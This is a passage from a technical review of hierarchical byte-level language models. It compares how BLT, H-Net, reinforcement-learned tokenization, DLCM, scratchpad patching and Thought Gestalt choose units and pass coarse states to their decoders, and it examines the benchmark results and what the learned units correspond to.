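Another option is to reuse the tokens of an existing BPE tokenizer as units. BPE is not incremental, because the tokenizer may cut the same letters differently once it sees the next ones. Dolga, Maystre and colleagues (2025), in *From Characters to Tokens*, solve this by adding an end marker to every token, which the fine decoder has to predict like any other symbol. Some tokens are very long, up to 93 bytes in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a second round of BPE shortens them:

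1. Set a maximum length $S$ for the symbols in a unit, including the end marker.
2. Among all tokens that are still too long, find the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and merge it into one new symbol.
3. Remove the tokens that now fit, and repeat until none are left.

For example, "This is" has eight symbols with its end marker. Merging each "is" into one symbol reduces this to six, which fits a maximum of $S = 6$. The second round changes only how the fine decoder writes a unit, so the coarse model still takes one step per original token.

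### Uncertainty about the next byte

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) uses a second, smaller language model to find the hard bytes. This model has 100 million parameters and reads up to 512 earlier bytes. At each position $i$, it assigns a probability $p_e$ to each of the 256 possible next bytes, and the entropy of this distribution measures its uncertainty:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}).$$

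A new unit starts at byte $i$ under one of two rules:

$$H(x_i) > \theta_g \qquad \text{or} \qquad H(x_i) - H(x_{i-1}) > \theta_r.$$

The global rule (left) cuts wherever uncertainty is high, and the relative rule (right) cuts wherever it jumps, since uncertainty normally falls as a word goes on. Engineers pick the threshold that gives the average unit length they want.

Pagnoni and colleagues plot the entropies for a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin". The entropy is above the threshold at "G" and "e" and then stays low, so "G" becomes a unit by itself and "eorge R.R. Martin" becomes the next one.

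Repetition also lowers entropy, so the units grew longer and longer in multiple-choice questions, which repeat many phrases. For their largest entropy-based model, Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used the relative rule and cleared the small model's context at every new line.

### H-Net: comparing neighbouring states

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. It starts from the assumption that a unit should end where the context changes. Two learned matrices turn each encoder vector $\hat{x}_t$ into a query $q_t = W_q \hat{x}_t$ and a key $k_t = W_k \hat{x}_t$. The boundary score compares the query with the key at the previous position:

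$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t^\top k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert \, \lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right), \qquad b_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Encoder vectors with $b_t = 1$ go to the coarse model, and the others skip it.

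A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so the prediction loss can't directly train the boundaries. H-Net gets around this with a smoothing step. Let $\hat{z}_j$ be the coarse model's output at boundary $j$ and $P_j$ the score there. The fine decoder receives

$$\bar{z}_j = P_j \hat{z}_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar{z}_{j-1}.$$

A small change in $P_j$ now changes the prediction slightly, so training can adjust $P_j$. When Hwang and colleagues removed this step, unit lengths fluctuated severely during training and predictions became much worse.

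Smoothing also means that H-Net's coarse states get some direct training to be useful beyond the next unit. In the strict two-level design, the fine decoder reads each state only while it writes the next unit. In H-Net, part of $\hat{z}_{j-1}$ carries over into the following unit, with weight $1 - P_j$. This weight is at most a half, and it is close to zero when the boundary score $P_j$ is close to 1.

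A ratio loss controls how often the coarse model runs. For a target of one boundary every $N$ positions,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big),$$

where $F$ is the fraction of positions that became boundaries and $G$ is the average score. $F$ comes from hard decisions, so the gradient flows only through $G$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}}{\partial G} = \frac{N(NF - 1)}{N-1}.$$

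This is positive when there are too many boundaries ($F > 1/N$), so training lowers the scores, and negative when there are too few, so training raises them. Its value doesn't depend on which bytes the boundaries fall on, so the ratio loss controls only the number of boundaries, and the model has to learn where to place them from the prediction loss.

The coarse model can itself be an H-Net, which gives a model with two stages of units.

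### Reinforcement learning

Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that computes a boundary probability for every byte and samples the boundaries from these probabilities. The network then predicts the text, and training makes the boundary choices that led to better predictions more likely.

The difficulty is to tell which boundary deserves the credit. Dauncey and Wattenhofer first subtract the part of the result that has nothing to do with boundaries. A simple output layer on the encoder predicts each byte without the coarse model, and the reward is the improvement over that prediction:

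$$R_i = \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a_{<i}) - \log p^{\text{early}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $a$ stands for the boundary choices. A choice at byte $i$ earns the rewards of all later bytes, discounted by distance:

$$G_i = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j R_{i+j+1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

Training subtracts the batch average at the same position from $G_i$ and uses the difference to raise or lower the probability of the choice. With this discount, a byte 100 places later still counts about 37% as much as the next one. Predictions some 20 units ahead can therefore influence where boundaries are placed, but the state at a boundary does not necessarily contain information about text that far away.

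Wu, Ankireddy and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to time series in *Dynamic Tokenization via Reinforcement Patching*. They argue that H-Net's assumption about context changes is a human intuition, and that the best boundaries for prediction might be elsewhere.

### Merging tokens into "concepts"

*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (2026), from ByteDance and several universities, describes a model (DLCM) that groups ordinary tokens into units with a target length of about four tokens. Its boundary score is almost the same as H-Net's. The model averages the encoder vectors inside each unit, runs the coarse model on the averages, and lets the fine decoder read the results through cross-attention. The target length applies to the whole training batch, so dense passages can have shorter units than easy ones. The paper calls these units concepts, but defines a concept only as a variable-length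 segment found in the network's internal vectors.

As printed, the attention rule would let a token attend to the average of its own unit, including tokens the model has yet to predict. The working model presumably leaves out the unfinished unit, because this leak would have sharply lowered the loss inside units, and the measured losses there are mixed.

### One sentence, cut in seven ways

The table shows "The cat sat on the mat." split by several rules, with underscores for spaces. Only the first two rows follow exactly from their rules.

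| Rule | Units | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches of four bytes | `The_ / cat_ / sat_ / on_t / he_m / at.` | Exact |
| Space-like bytes | `The_ / cat_ / sat_ / on_ / the_ / mat.` | Exact |
| BPE tokens | `The / _cat / _sat / _on / _the / _mat / .` | Illustrative: typical of an English tokenizer |
| Next-byte entropy | `The_ / cat_ / sat_on_the_ / mat.` | Illustrative: the entropies are invented |
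| H-Net, second stage | `The_cat_ / sat_on_ / the_mat.` | Illustrative: follows the pattern in published examples |
| Reinforcement learning, target of two bytes | `Th / e_ / ca / t_ / sa / t_ / on / _t / he / _m / at / .` | Illustrative: follows the reported pattern |
| DLCM | `The cat / sat on / the mat` | Drawing in the paper, not the output of a trained model |

In the entropy row, "sat on the" forms one unit because each word makes the next easy to guess, even though it isn't a grammatical phrase.

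### How well the models predict

Pagnoni and colleagues ran the largest scaling study of these designs. They trained BLT and token-based transformers of 1 to 8 billion parameters with the same amount of compute, using the ratio of data to model size that is best for token models. BLT matched or beat the token models, except that with eight-byte units it was worse than a model with Llama 2's tokenizer at the smallest size. It was better than that model at the largest size.

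Another comparison held the cost of generating text constant, so models with longer units could have larger coarse models:

| Llama 2 tokens | Llama 3 tokens | BLT, 6-byte units | BLT, 8-byte units | Best data size for token model | BLT overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470M | 450M | 610M | 760M | 50B bytes | 150B bytes |
| 3.6B | 3.9B | 5.2B | 6.6B | 400B bytes | 1T bytes |

Token models are therefore the better choice for short training runs. But developers usually train on much more than the compute-optimal amount of data, because this lets them use a smaller model, which takes less compute to run.

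Pagnoni and colleagues also trained three 8-billion-parameter models with equal training computation and tested them on seven tasks. The entropy-based BLT averaged 61.1%, the Llama 3 baseline 60.0% and a version of BLT with space boundaries 58.0%. But they had lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for the tests, which gave the entropy-based model more coarse steps and raised its scores. The space version's units averaged 6.1 bytes, compared with 4.5 for the entropy-based model, so it needed less computation to generate text. The scores alone therefore don't show that entropy boundaries are better placed.

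The H-Net experiments isolate the boundary rule better. Hwang and colleagues trained all their models on the same educational web text, about 460 billion bytes, with roughly equal computation per byte. One version of H-Net keeps the whole architecture but cuts at space-like bytes. The results for the larger of two scales were:

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per unit | Overtakes token model after | Final bits per byte | Average on seven tasks |
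|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token transformer | 1.3B | 4.6 | – | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net, spaces | 1.6B | 6.0 | 200B bytes | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one stage | 1.3B | 4.7 | 100B bytes | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two stages | 1.6B | 6.9 | 30B bytes | 0.715 | 58.2% |

One stage of learned boundaries overtook the token model sooner than spaces did, but it finished slightly behind the space version. In English, then, learning the boundaries gained nothing over cutting at spaces by the end of training. Much of H-Net's progress over SpaceByte came from other changes. At the smaller scale, Hwang and colleagues' reimplementation of SpaceByte scored 0.791 bits per byte, and their improvements to the architecture and training brought this down to 0.755 with the same boundaries. (They note that their version was not fully faithful to the original.)

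Learned boundaries matter more where spaces mark units poorly. On Chinese, the two-stage H-Net scored 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.748 for the space version and 0.740 for a token model. On code, both H-Nets scored 0.316, and the token model scored 0.338.

The two-stage model is clearly the best on English, but not necessarily because it found a higher level of meaning. Its units are longer than those of the one-stage model, so it could have more parameters for the same computation. Results in *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this matters. They lengthened the units of one-stage models, used the saved computation for larger coarse models, and found that predictions kept improving as units grew past the average length of a BPE token. Their larger H-Net, with 2.2 billion parameters, also beat a token model trained with equal computation, 47.3% to 44.3% over eight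 tests. This supports H-Net's advantage on a different mix of data.

The rankings differ at small scale. Dauncey and Wattenhofer compared boundary rules in models of 147 million parameters. Evenly spaced boundaries scored 1.376 bits per byte, H-Net 1.386, BPE boundaries 1.299 and their reinforcement learning method 1.297. A simpler version of their method, which ignores where the previous boundaries were, scored 1.280. The comparison may understate H-Net's performance because the byte-level layers were transformers. Hwang and colleagues found that H-Net works much worse with transformers there than with the recurrent Mamba layers it normally uses.

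Entropy boundaries also did poorly in the small models of Dolga and colleagues. Their best result was 1.20 bits per byte, compared with 1.14 for spaces and 1.11 for BPE units with end markers. Dolga and colleagues think a likely cause is that the separate small model that supplied the entropies had been trained on different data.

The main result in *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (DLCM) is an average gain of 2.69% over 12 zero-shot tasks, which test a model without giving it examples. This doesn't match the paper's table, where the 12 scores average 42.24% for DLCM and 41.23% for the baseline, a gain of 1.01 percentage points. On four of the tasks, both models score close to guessing level. The paper describes the models as matched, but DLCM has 2.3 billion parameters and the baseline has 1.3 billion. The conference abstract reports the gain with about 34% fewer inference operations, while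 the January 2026 version reports the same gain with equal operations. At most one of these can describe the comparison in the table. A larger coarse model could plausibly give a modest benefit with similar computation, but the results do not establish more than that.

### What the learned units correspond to

Hwang and colleagues rely mainly on pictures of where boundaries fall. The one-stage H-Net puts most boundaries at spaces, much like SpaceByte. In the two-stage model, the first stage marks spaces and the first few letters of each word. The second stage forms units like "the backbone", "such as" and the list number "(ii)".

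In the same English data, cutting at space-like bytes gives units averaging 6.0 bytes, or about one word with its space. The second-stage units average 6.9 bytes, only about 15% longer, so units of one word or less must far outnumber those that join two words. DLCM's units of four tokens probably span about three words, but its segmentation into "the cat" and "sat on" is only an illustration.

Other groups' H-Nets have produced units that follow word boundaries less closely. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net that split "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", grouped "ecking" with "the", and divided "model" among three units. A version with an adaptive target length kept both words whole. These few examples were chosen to favour the new method, so they don't show how often such splits happen.

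*H-Net++* (2025) compared learned boundaries with reference morpheme boundaries in Persian. Morphemes are the smallest meaningful parts of a word, such as roots and endings, and Persian words often contain several. H-Net++ had an F1 score of 73.8%, compared with 68.4% for the original H-Net. F1 combines how many reference boundaries a model finds with how many of its own are correct. The learned units therefore match word parts fairly well, but this is evidence about word structure, not about much larger units such as ideas or arguments.

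Running the large layers on word-sized units may also make a model worse at manipulating the characters in a word. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found that plain byte-level models consistently beat hierarchical ones at this. They attribute the difference mainly to attention between individual bytes.

### Would pure compression draw the same boundaries?

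A model can divide text into words and phrases by itself without its coarse level working with ideas. A system designed only to predict bytes efficiently would cut in many of the same places, because uncertainty peaks at the start of a word and the later words of a fixed expression are predictable. BLT finds such boundaries with a small model that only estimates the next byte.

When boundaries based on predictability would differ from those based on meaning, models tend to follow predictability. BLT's unit "eorge R.R. Martin" starts after the G, the one letter needed to predict the rest of the name. Dauncey and Wattenhofer trained a model on Python code, where the text of the Apache License often appears. The model learned to use little coarse computation on the licence, whose sentences are as meaningful as those in any other legal text but easy to predict after thousands of repetitions.

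The units also depend on the computing budget. With a target of one boundary every four or six bytes, the model trained with reinforcement learning put boundaries at spaces. With a target of one every two bytes, it put them almost exactly two bytes apart, with extra boundaries at full stops. If the model had learned natural units of meaning, it would probably have kept the word boundaries and added finer ones between them.

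Prediction alone doesn't seem to favour long units. According to Dauncey and Wattenhofer, a model with no limit on boundaries puts one at every byte. DLCM drifted in a similar way when the prediction loss could influence a learned boundary detector. The detector first reduced sequences of 8,192 tokens to about 2,000 units, but the number later rose to about 4,300. A simpler rule based on cosine similarity stayed near 2,000, so *Dynamic Large Concept Models* recommends keeping the boundary decision separate from the prediction loss. Long units are thus mainly a way to save computation, though they can improve predictions when the saved computation is used for a larger model.

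H-Net does not fit a simple surprise rule, however. Neitemeier and colleagues measured how hard the byte after a boundary is, compared with the average byte:

$$B = \frac{\text{average surprise of the byte after a boundary}}{\text{average surprise of all bytes}},$$

where surprise is the model's prediction loss on a byte. Evenly spaced boundaries give a value of 1. They also built a variant, SOMBRERO, with a different smoothing step and an extra loss that pushes boundaries towards surprising bytes:

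| Model | Size | $B$ | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced boundaries | 1B | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| H-Net | 1B | 1.19 | 0.670 |
| SOMBRERO | 1B | 3.04 | 0.657 |
| H-Net | 2.2B | 2.00 | 0.6126 |
| SOMBRERO | 2.2B | 3.13 | 0.6128 |

The smaller H-Net predicted far better than the model with evenly spaced boundaries, even though its boundaries were barely aligned with surprise. The value of 1.19 is also hard to reconcile with boundaries that fall mostly at spaces, since the first letter of a word should be much harder to predict than the average byte. This H-Net may have learned different units from the one in Hwang and colleagues' figures. It was trained on German, code and mathematics as well as English, with a much stronger ratio loss.

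At the larger size, the two models predicted equally well even though their boundaries clearly differed. The position of the boundaries is therefore a poor indicator of how good the coarse level is. Zheng and colleagues' results also support this, because their updates inside a patch removed most of the difference between boundary rules.

Some published examples fit the idea of more abstract units. When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a text, H-Net often still separated the words, so it doesn't just react to the space character. But the first letter of a word is hard to predict with or without a space before it, and a model that cuts only at surprising bytes might do the same. H-Net also kept "the backbone" as one unit, which looks more like grammar. A surprise rule would probably cut between the two words, since "backbone" is normally difficult to guess after "the". It would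 take many such cases to show a pattern. A fair test would compare H-Net's boundaries with those of a small next-byte model that makes the same number of cuts. Only phrase boundaries that H-Net finds and the small model misses would be evidence of anything beyond surprise.

Even if a model's boundaries matched phrases perfectly, that would not show whether its coarse model plans ahead. A boundary determines when the coarse model runs and which stretch of past text its newest input covers. The resulting coarse states could still help only to predict the next word.

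## How the coarse state reaches the fine decoder, and what goes around it

The information a coarse state must contain depends on how the state connects to the fine decoder and on how much earlier text the decoder can attend to directly.

### Three ways to pass on the state

The Block Transformer puts the state in front of the new unit as prefix vectors, which the fine decoder's attention reads as if they were earlier tokens. Many byte-level models instead supply the state at every position. Zheng and colleagues copy it to each byte and add it to that byte's own vector. LOCAL64 concatenates the two vectors and uses a learned matrix to bring the result back to the original width. These two methods are closely related, because a matrix applied to concatenated vectors splits into two blocks:

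$$W\begin{bmatrix} x \\ h \end{bmatrix} = W_x x + W_h h.$$

Concatenation therefore amounts to transforming the byte vector $x$ and the state $h$ separately and adding the results.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) uses cross-attention, in which the byte vectors supply the queries and the coarse state supplies the keys and values:

1. A learned projection splits the state into several smaller vectors.
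2. In each layer of the fine decoder, the byte's vector $d$ gives a query $q$, and each piece $m$ of the state gives a key $k_m$ and a value $v_m$.
3. The layer compares the query with the keys and adds a weighted average of the values to the byte's vector:

$$d' = d + W_o \sum_m a_m v_m, \qquad a = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors.

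4. An ordinary transformer layer then processes $d'$.

Cross-attention lets different bytes draw on different parts of the same state. If the state were a single piece, its attention weight would always be 1, and cross-attention would just add a transformed copy of the state.

Zheng and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving their fine decoder cross-attention to the state instead of copying and adding it. But in the Block Transformer, prefix vectors beat both alternatives, perhaps because that model has no bypass, so the form of this one connection matters more.

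In BLT, each byte attends to the pieces of only one coarse state. *KazByte* (2026) describes a byte-level adapter for Kazakh that uses the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, as its coarse model. Its fine decoder can attend to the states of all earlier patches. Some sentence-level models also attend to a memory of sentence vectors. In such designs the newest state doesn't have to repeat information from older states, so a probe that reads only the newest state could miss some of what the decoder can use.

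### The one-unit delay

During training, the model processes a whole text at once, including the parts it has to predict. Suppose the text is "The cat sat " in patches of four bytes. The coarse state computed after "sat " can contain all four bytes of that patch. If the fine decoder received this state while predicting "sat ", it could learn to copy the answer. The training loss would fall to almost nothing, but the model would be useless for generating text, because the patch doesn't exist yet when the model has to generate it.

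The model therefore uses each state one unit late. Let $x_n$ be the encoder's vector for byte $n$, which lies in patch $\ell$, and let $h_\ell$ be the coarse state after that patch. In Zheng and colleagues' models, the fine decoder's input at byte $n$ is

$$u_n = \begin{cases} h_\ell + x_n & \text{if } n \text{ is the last byte of patch } \ell \\ h_{\ell-1} + x_n & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

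leaving out the projections that match the vectors' widths. Each position predicts the byte after it. The space at the end of "cat " completes its patch, so this position gets the new state and predicts "s". The positions of "s", "a" and "t" predict the next three bytes, and they still use the state from "cat ". All four bytes of "sat " therefore depend on the same coarse state.

### Bypasses

In a strict design, the coarse state is the fine decoder's only source of information about earlier units. For example, the fine decoder of Dolga and colleagues receives only the previous coarse state and the symbols it has already generated in the current unit.

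Most byte-level models have a bypass. One kind is a sliding attention window that crosses unit boundaries, as in LOCAL64. Another is a residual connection that carries the encoder's byte vectors directly to the fine decoder. Each vector can contain information about much more than one byte. In the original BLT, described by Pagnoni and colleagues, the encoder attends to a window of earlier bytes that can extend over several patches. It also adds learned embeddings for groups of the last three to eight bytes. In the models of Zheng and colleagues, the encoder's attention has no window, so a byte vector can carry information from anywhere in the 8,192-byte context.

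| Model | How the state enters | Earlier text the decoder can reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| Block Transformer | Prefix vectors | None |
| KazByte | Cross-attention to all earlier states | None |
| LOCAL64 | Concatenation at every byte | Up to 127 bytes back, through two layers with 64-byte windows |
| Original BLT | Cross-attention in every decoder layer | At least a window of recent bytes, through the encoder's vectors |
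| Models with scratchpads | Addition at every byte | The whole context, through the encoder and the decoder's own attention |

### What training rewards the state for

Let $U$ be the next unit, $h$ the coarse state and $L$ the earlier text that the fine decoder can reach through a bypass. An ideal decoder without the state would have an average loss of $H(U \mid L)$, the uncertainty about $U$ that remains once $L$ is known. With the state, its loss would be $H(U \mid L, h)$. The state lowers the loss by the difference, which is the conditional mutual information

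$$I(U; h \mid L) = H(U \mid L) - H(U \mid L, h).$$

In a strict design, $L$ is empty, so the state's contribution is all the information it carries about the next unit, $I(U; h)$. With a bypass, its contribution is only the information about that unit that the local text doesn't already provide.

Consider a made-up letter. About 600 bytes ago, it mentioned that the writer is in Rome, though it could equally well have been Oslo. About 30 bytes ago, it mentioned that she is visiting Anna, though it could have been Omar. Each name fills one four-byte patch, and the letter is about to repeat one of them. Choosing between two equally likely names takes one bit of information. The table shows how much the state can contribute in a strict design and in one whose decoder can reach 127 bytes back:

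| Next unit | What the recent text reveals | Strict design | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna or Omar | The name itself | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Rome or Oslo | Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rome or Oslo | A clue that is right 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

A probe would probably find "Anna" in the strict model's state. It might not find her in the state of the model with a bypass, although that model can predict her name just as well. The bypass model's state would also look more "global", because training rewards it for carrying the city and not the latest name. The city is just an older piece of the record, but carrying it could easily be mistaken for a step towards planning. The strict model's state has to carry a lot of recent wording, which could make a plan harder to notice if there is one.

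This argument comes from *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016), a paper on image models. A variational autoencoder turns each example into a code and learns to reconstruct the example from it. Earlier researchers had found that a powerful decoder tends to ignore the code, and had often blamed difficulties in training. Chen and colleagues showed that in most practical cases ignoring the code is the best solution even with perfect training, because the loss penalizes information in the code and so favours a decoder that models whatever it can without it. They used this result to control what the code stores. For example, a decoder that sees only a small window of neighbouring pixels can model texture but needs the code for overall shapes.

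Two-level language models have no such penalty, so if the decoder can already see "Anna", training neither rewards nor penalizes the coarse state for containing her name. The name may well stay in the state, because the coarse model has read it and may have used it to compute something else. So finding recent words in a coarse state doesn't show that the fine decoder gets them from there.

The formula also assumes an ideal decoder. When the bypass covers the whole context, $I(U; h \mid L) = 0$, for the same reason that a coarse state adds nothing to an all-powerful baseline in the surplus test. The state still helps in practice because real decoders are small. In the 2-billion-parameter models of Zheng and colleagues, the encoder and fine decoder have four layers each, while the coarse model has 16 layers that are twice as wide. The state's practical value is therefore better measured by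 the difference in loss between a real decoder trained with the state and one trained without it.

### Stale states and scratchpads

Because of the one-unit delay, the coarse state gets older as the decoder writes. With patches of $P$ bytes, the decoder has written $P-1$ bytes since the last state when it predicts the last byte of a patch. The average over the whole patch is $(P-1)/2$, or 1.5 bytes for four-byte patches and 7.5 for 16-byte patches.

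Suppose a 16-byte patch is "composer Mozart ". In a standard model, the decoder predicts the "M" with a coarse state computed before "composer". The decoder can see that word, but the large coarse model hasn't processed it. Zheng and colleagues introduced Scratchpad Patching in May 2026 to update the coarse state mid-patch. If the byte after "composer " is uncertain enough, the model pools the patch's first nine bytes into a temporary unit, called a scratchpad, and runs the coarse model on it to get a fresh state for "Mozart ".

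The benefit was large for multiple-choice questions, and it was also large for writing code. The table gives the percentage of short Python problems that models with about 2 billion parameters solved on the first attempt, in two standard benchmarks:

| Model | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain byte-level | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary tokens | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| 8-byte patches | 24.1 | 13.0 |
| 8-byte patches with scratchpads | 32.1 | 15.9 |
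| 16-byte patches | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| 16-byte patches with scratchpads | 27.5 | 14.8 |

With scratchpads, the coarse model in the eight-byte design ran about once every three bytes, and training took 1.74 times as much computation. At 500 million parameters, the eight-byte model with scratchpads still predicted text worse than a plain byte-level model (0.743 bits per byte against 0.728), but at 2 billion parameters and the same amount of data, the two performed about equally well. Each result comes from a single training run.

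With 16-byte patches, the coarse model's cache shrinks by a factor of 16, but the total memory saving is smaller because the encoder and decoder still store entries for every byte. Zheng and colleagues estimate that with eight-byte patches, the three caches together are 33% of the size of the plain model's cache. The same calculation gives about 28% with 16-byte patches.

On ordinary prose, updating at every byte gave slightly worse predictions than updating only at uncertain bytes. Scratchpads also made the H-Net version worse at equal training computation, perhaps because its updates often came one byte away from a patch boundary and repeated nearly the same work.

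Scratchpads add only the coarse model's processing, so the gains show that a state computed 10 or 15 bytes ago is a poor substitute for a fresh one. This fits the compression account. But even a state that holds a good plan to name a composer might benefit from an update once the decoder has written "composer ", because the next byte depends on the exact wording, which the plan wouldn't contain.

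### Several bytes per step

Methods in two 2026 papers make the fine decoder write further ahead before the coarse model runs again. They are meant to speed up generation, but their accuracy at increasing distances also seems to measure horizon.

*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods, including BLT-S, which works with an ordinary BLT and needs no new training. BLT normally stops the fine decoder at each patch boundary, on average after four bytes. In BLT-S, the decoder instead continues from the same coarse state until it has drafted 4, 8 or 16 bytes. The full model then checks the draft, accepts all bytes before the first one that differs from its own prediction, corrects that byte and discards the rest. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely byte, the final text is the same as without drafting. For French-to-English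 translation with 16-byte drafts, the 3-billion-parameter model ran its coarse part 87 times per output instead of 308.

The share of drafted bytes that the full model accepts falls as the drafts get longer. Let $A_k$ be this share for drafts of $k$ bytes. The expected number of accepted bytes is $kA_k$, so the average chance of acceptance for bytes 9 to 16 is roughly

$$\frac{16A_{16} - 8A_8}{8}.$$

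This is only an estimate, because drafts of different lengths start at different places in the text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the results are:

| Task | $A_4$ | $A_8$ | $A_{16}$ | Bytes 5–8 (estimate) | Bytes 9–16 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 94.9% | 87.2% | 69.9% | 79% | 53% |
| HumanEval | 98.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93% | 80% |
| MBPP | 98.2% | 94.8% | 84.4% | 91% | 74% |

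These figures measure how many bytes agree before the first mismatch, which is about 11 for 16-byte translation drafts. They differ from the accuracy at each position because one mismatch also rejects every byte after it, including correct ones.

One coarse state appears to support almost three patches of text, but the decoder could produce much of that text as a small language model in its own right. It has 160 million parameters and sees all earlier bytes and its own draft. Most bytes are also very easy to predict. *Byte Language Models* reports that a 1-billion-parameter BLT has a loss below 0.1 bits on 59% of bytes, and that the high losses are concentrated near the boundaries of words and similar stretches. The same paper used a plain 200-million-parameter byte transformer to draft text for a plain 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model accepted 90.6% of the drafted bytes, or about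 9.5 per check, and neither model has a coarse state. The test procedures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that long drafts can be accepted without a coarse state.

BLT-D, which Kallini and colleagues introduced, comes closer to testing horizon because it is trained to predict further ahead. At the start of each patch after the first, training adds a block of 4, 8 or 16 bytes, hides a random selection of them and has the decoder predict the hidden ones. All of these predictions use the coarse state from before the patch. With 16-byte blocks, that state is trained to help predict text about three patches beyond the next one.

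BLT-D can predict all the bytes in a block in one step, before any of them is fixed. The model then checks them against its ordinary next-byte predictions. With 16-byte blocks at 3 billion parameters, it accepted 60% of the bytes in French-to-English translation and 81% on HumanEval, or about 10 and 13 bytes per block. So a good deal of information about the next two or three words is available before the model writes any of them. Some of this information may reach the decoder through its direct access to the earlier text, and in translation the source sentence already determines most of what comes next.

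The longer blocks also lowered benchmark scores. Without the check, and with several filling steps per block, the translation score fell from 40.7 for ordinary BLT to 38.1, 37.1 and 34.1 for blocks of 4, 8 and 16 bytes. On HumanEval, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 9.8% with 16-byte blocks. Next-byte prediction also got worse, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropping from 41.2% to 37.1%. Information about distant bytes might compete with information about the next one, either in the coarse state or in the small decoder.

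In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (August 2026), the model writes one of its own learned units per step. An ordinary output head predicts the next byte, and a second head, with two transformer layers, predicts the bytes after it in parallel. The second head's inputs are copies of the coarse state added to a pooled vector of the unit just read, so it gets no separate vectors for individual bytes. This tests the coarse level somewhat more cleanly than BLT-S does, although the pooled vector still bypasses the coarse model.

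The model has 373 million parameters and units of about three bytes. In translation and summarization, the next-byte head accepted about 80% of the second head's candidate bytes when there were three per step, and about 46% when there were seven. (The paper's text gives 78 to 84% for the longer setting, but its table gives 46 to 52%, including checks by another model.) The four extra candidates therefore added only about one accepted byte per step. On this evidence, useful prediction hardly extends beyond the current unit. But the second head was trained to predict only bytes within a unit, so its failure further out may be due to the head rather than the state.

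The model can also skip the check and accept every byte it gives a probability of at least 90%. Under this rule, it accepted 46 to 52% of candidates. A baseline with a separate small network for each future byte accepted 58 to 65%, but its output was worse at comparable speed. Acceptance under this rule measures confidence, and the baseline often gave wrong bytes a high probability.

Exact agreement is also the wrong measure for an abstract plan. If the decoder drafts "film" and the full model predicts "movie", the draft is rejected at the first letter, even if both would have continued with the same idea. Acceptance may also fall with distance simply because a longer draft includes more word beginnings, where bytes are hardest to predict. To isolate the coarse state's effect, one could give the decoder the same earlier bytes but replace the newest state with an older or blank one. The drop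 in accuracy at each distance would show how far ahead the state helps.

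## Sentence vectors learned from the next-token loss

Thought Gestalt (TG), a model that Borazjanizadeh and McClelland introduced in December 2025, keeps one vector for each recent sentence. Large Concept Models and SONAR-LLM also work with sentences, but they learn to output a vector for the next one. TG learns its vectors entirely from the ordinary next-token loss, with no separate target for them, so they show what that loss alone produces when each unit is a sentence.

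Borazjanizadeh and McClelland drew on an observation from psychology that people soon forget the exact wording of what they read but remember the events it described. They wanted a language model to form memories of this kind, and hoped it would then need less training text.

### One sentence at a time

TG uses a single stack of 12 transformer layers, with no separate coarse model, to predict tokens and produce sentence vectors. Layers that attend to the current sentence alternate with layers that attend to a memory of earlier sentence vectors. If a text begins "Anna hid the key in the vase. Then she went out.", the model can attend to the vector for the first sentence while it predicts the second.

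1. SaT Capped splits the text into sentences. It combines a neural network that detects sentence boundaries with a maximum length, here 64 tokens. The average sentence has about 25.
2. TG starts the second sentence with the vector of the first, in the position where most models have a fixed start marker.
3. It predicts "Then", "she" and so on. Each position can attend to earlier tokens in the same sentence and to the vectors in memory, but not to the words of the first sentence.
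4. At the end-of-sentence marker, TG takes the internal vector from layer 7 and passes it through a small network called the sentence head. The result is the sentence vector.
5. This vector goes into the memory, which has 40 slots, and the next sentence begins.

TG needs no splitter when it generates text, because it predicts the end markers itself.

If $u_t$ is sentence $t$ and $m_t$ its vector, the model computes

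$$p(u_t \mid m_{t-1}, \dots, m_{t-40}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_t = f(u_t, m_{t-1}, \dots, m_{t-40}).$$

There is no bypass, as in the Block Transformer, but the model can use 40 coarse states at once instead of one.

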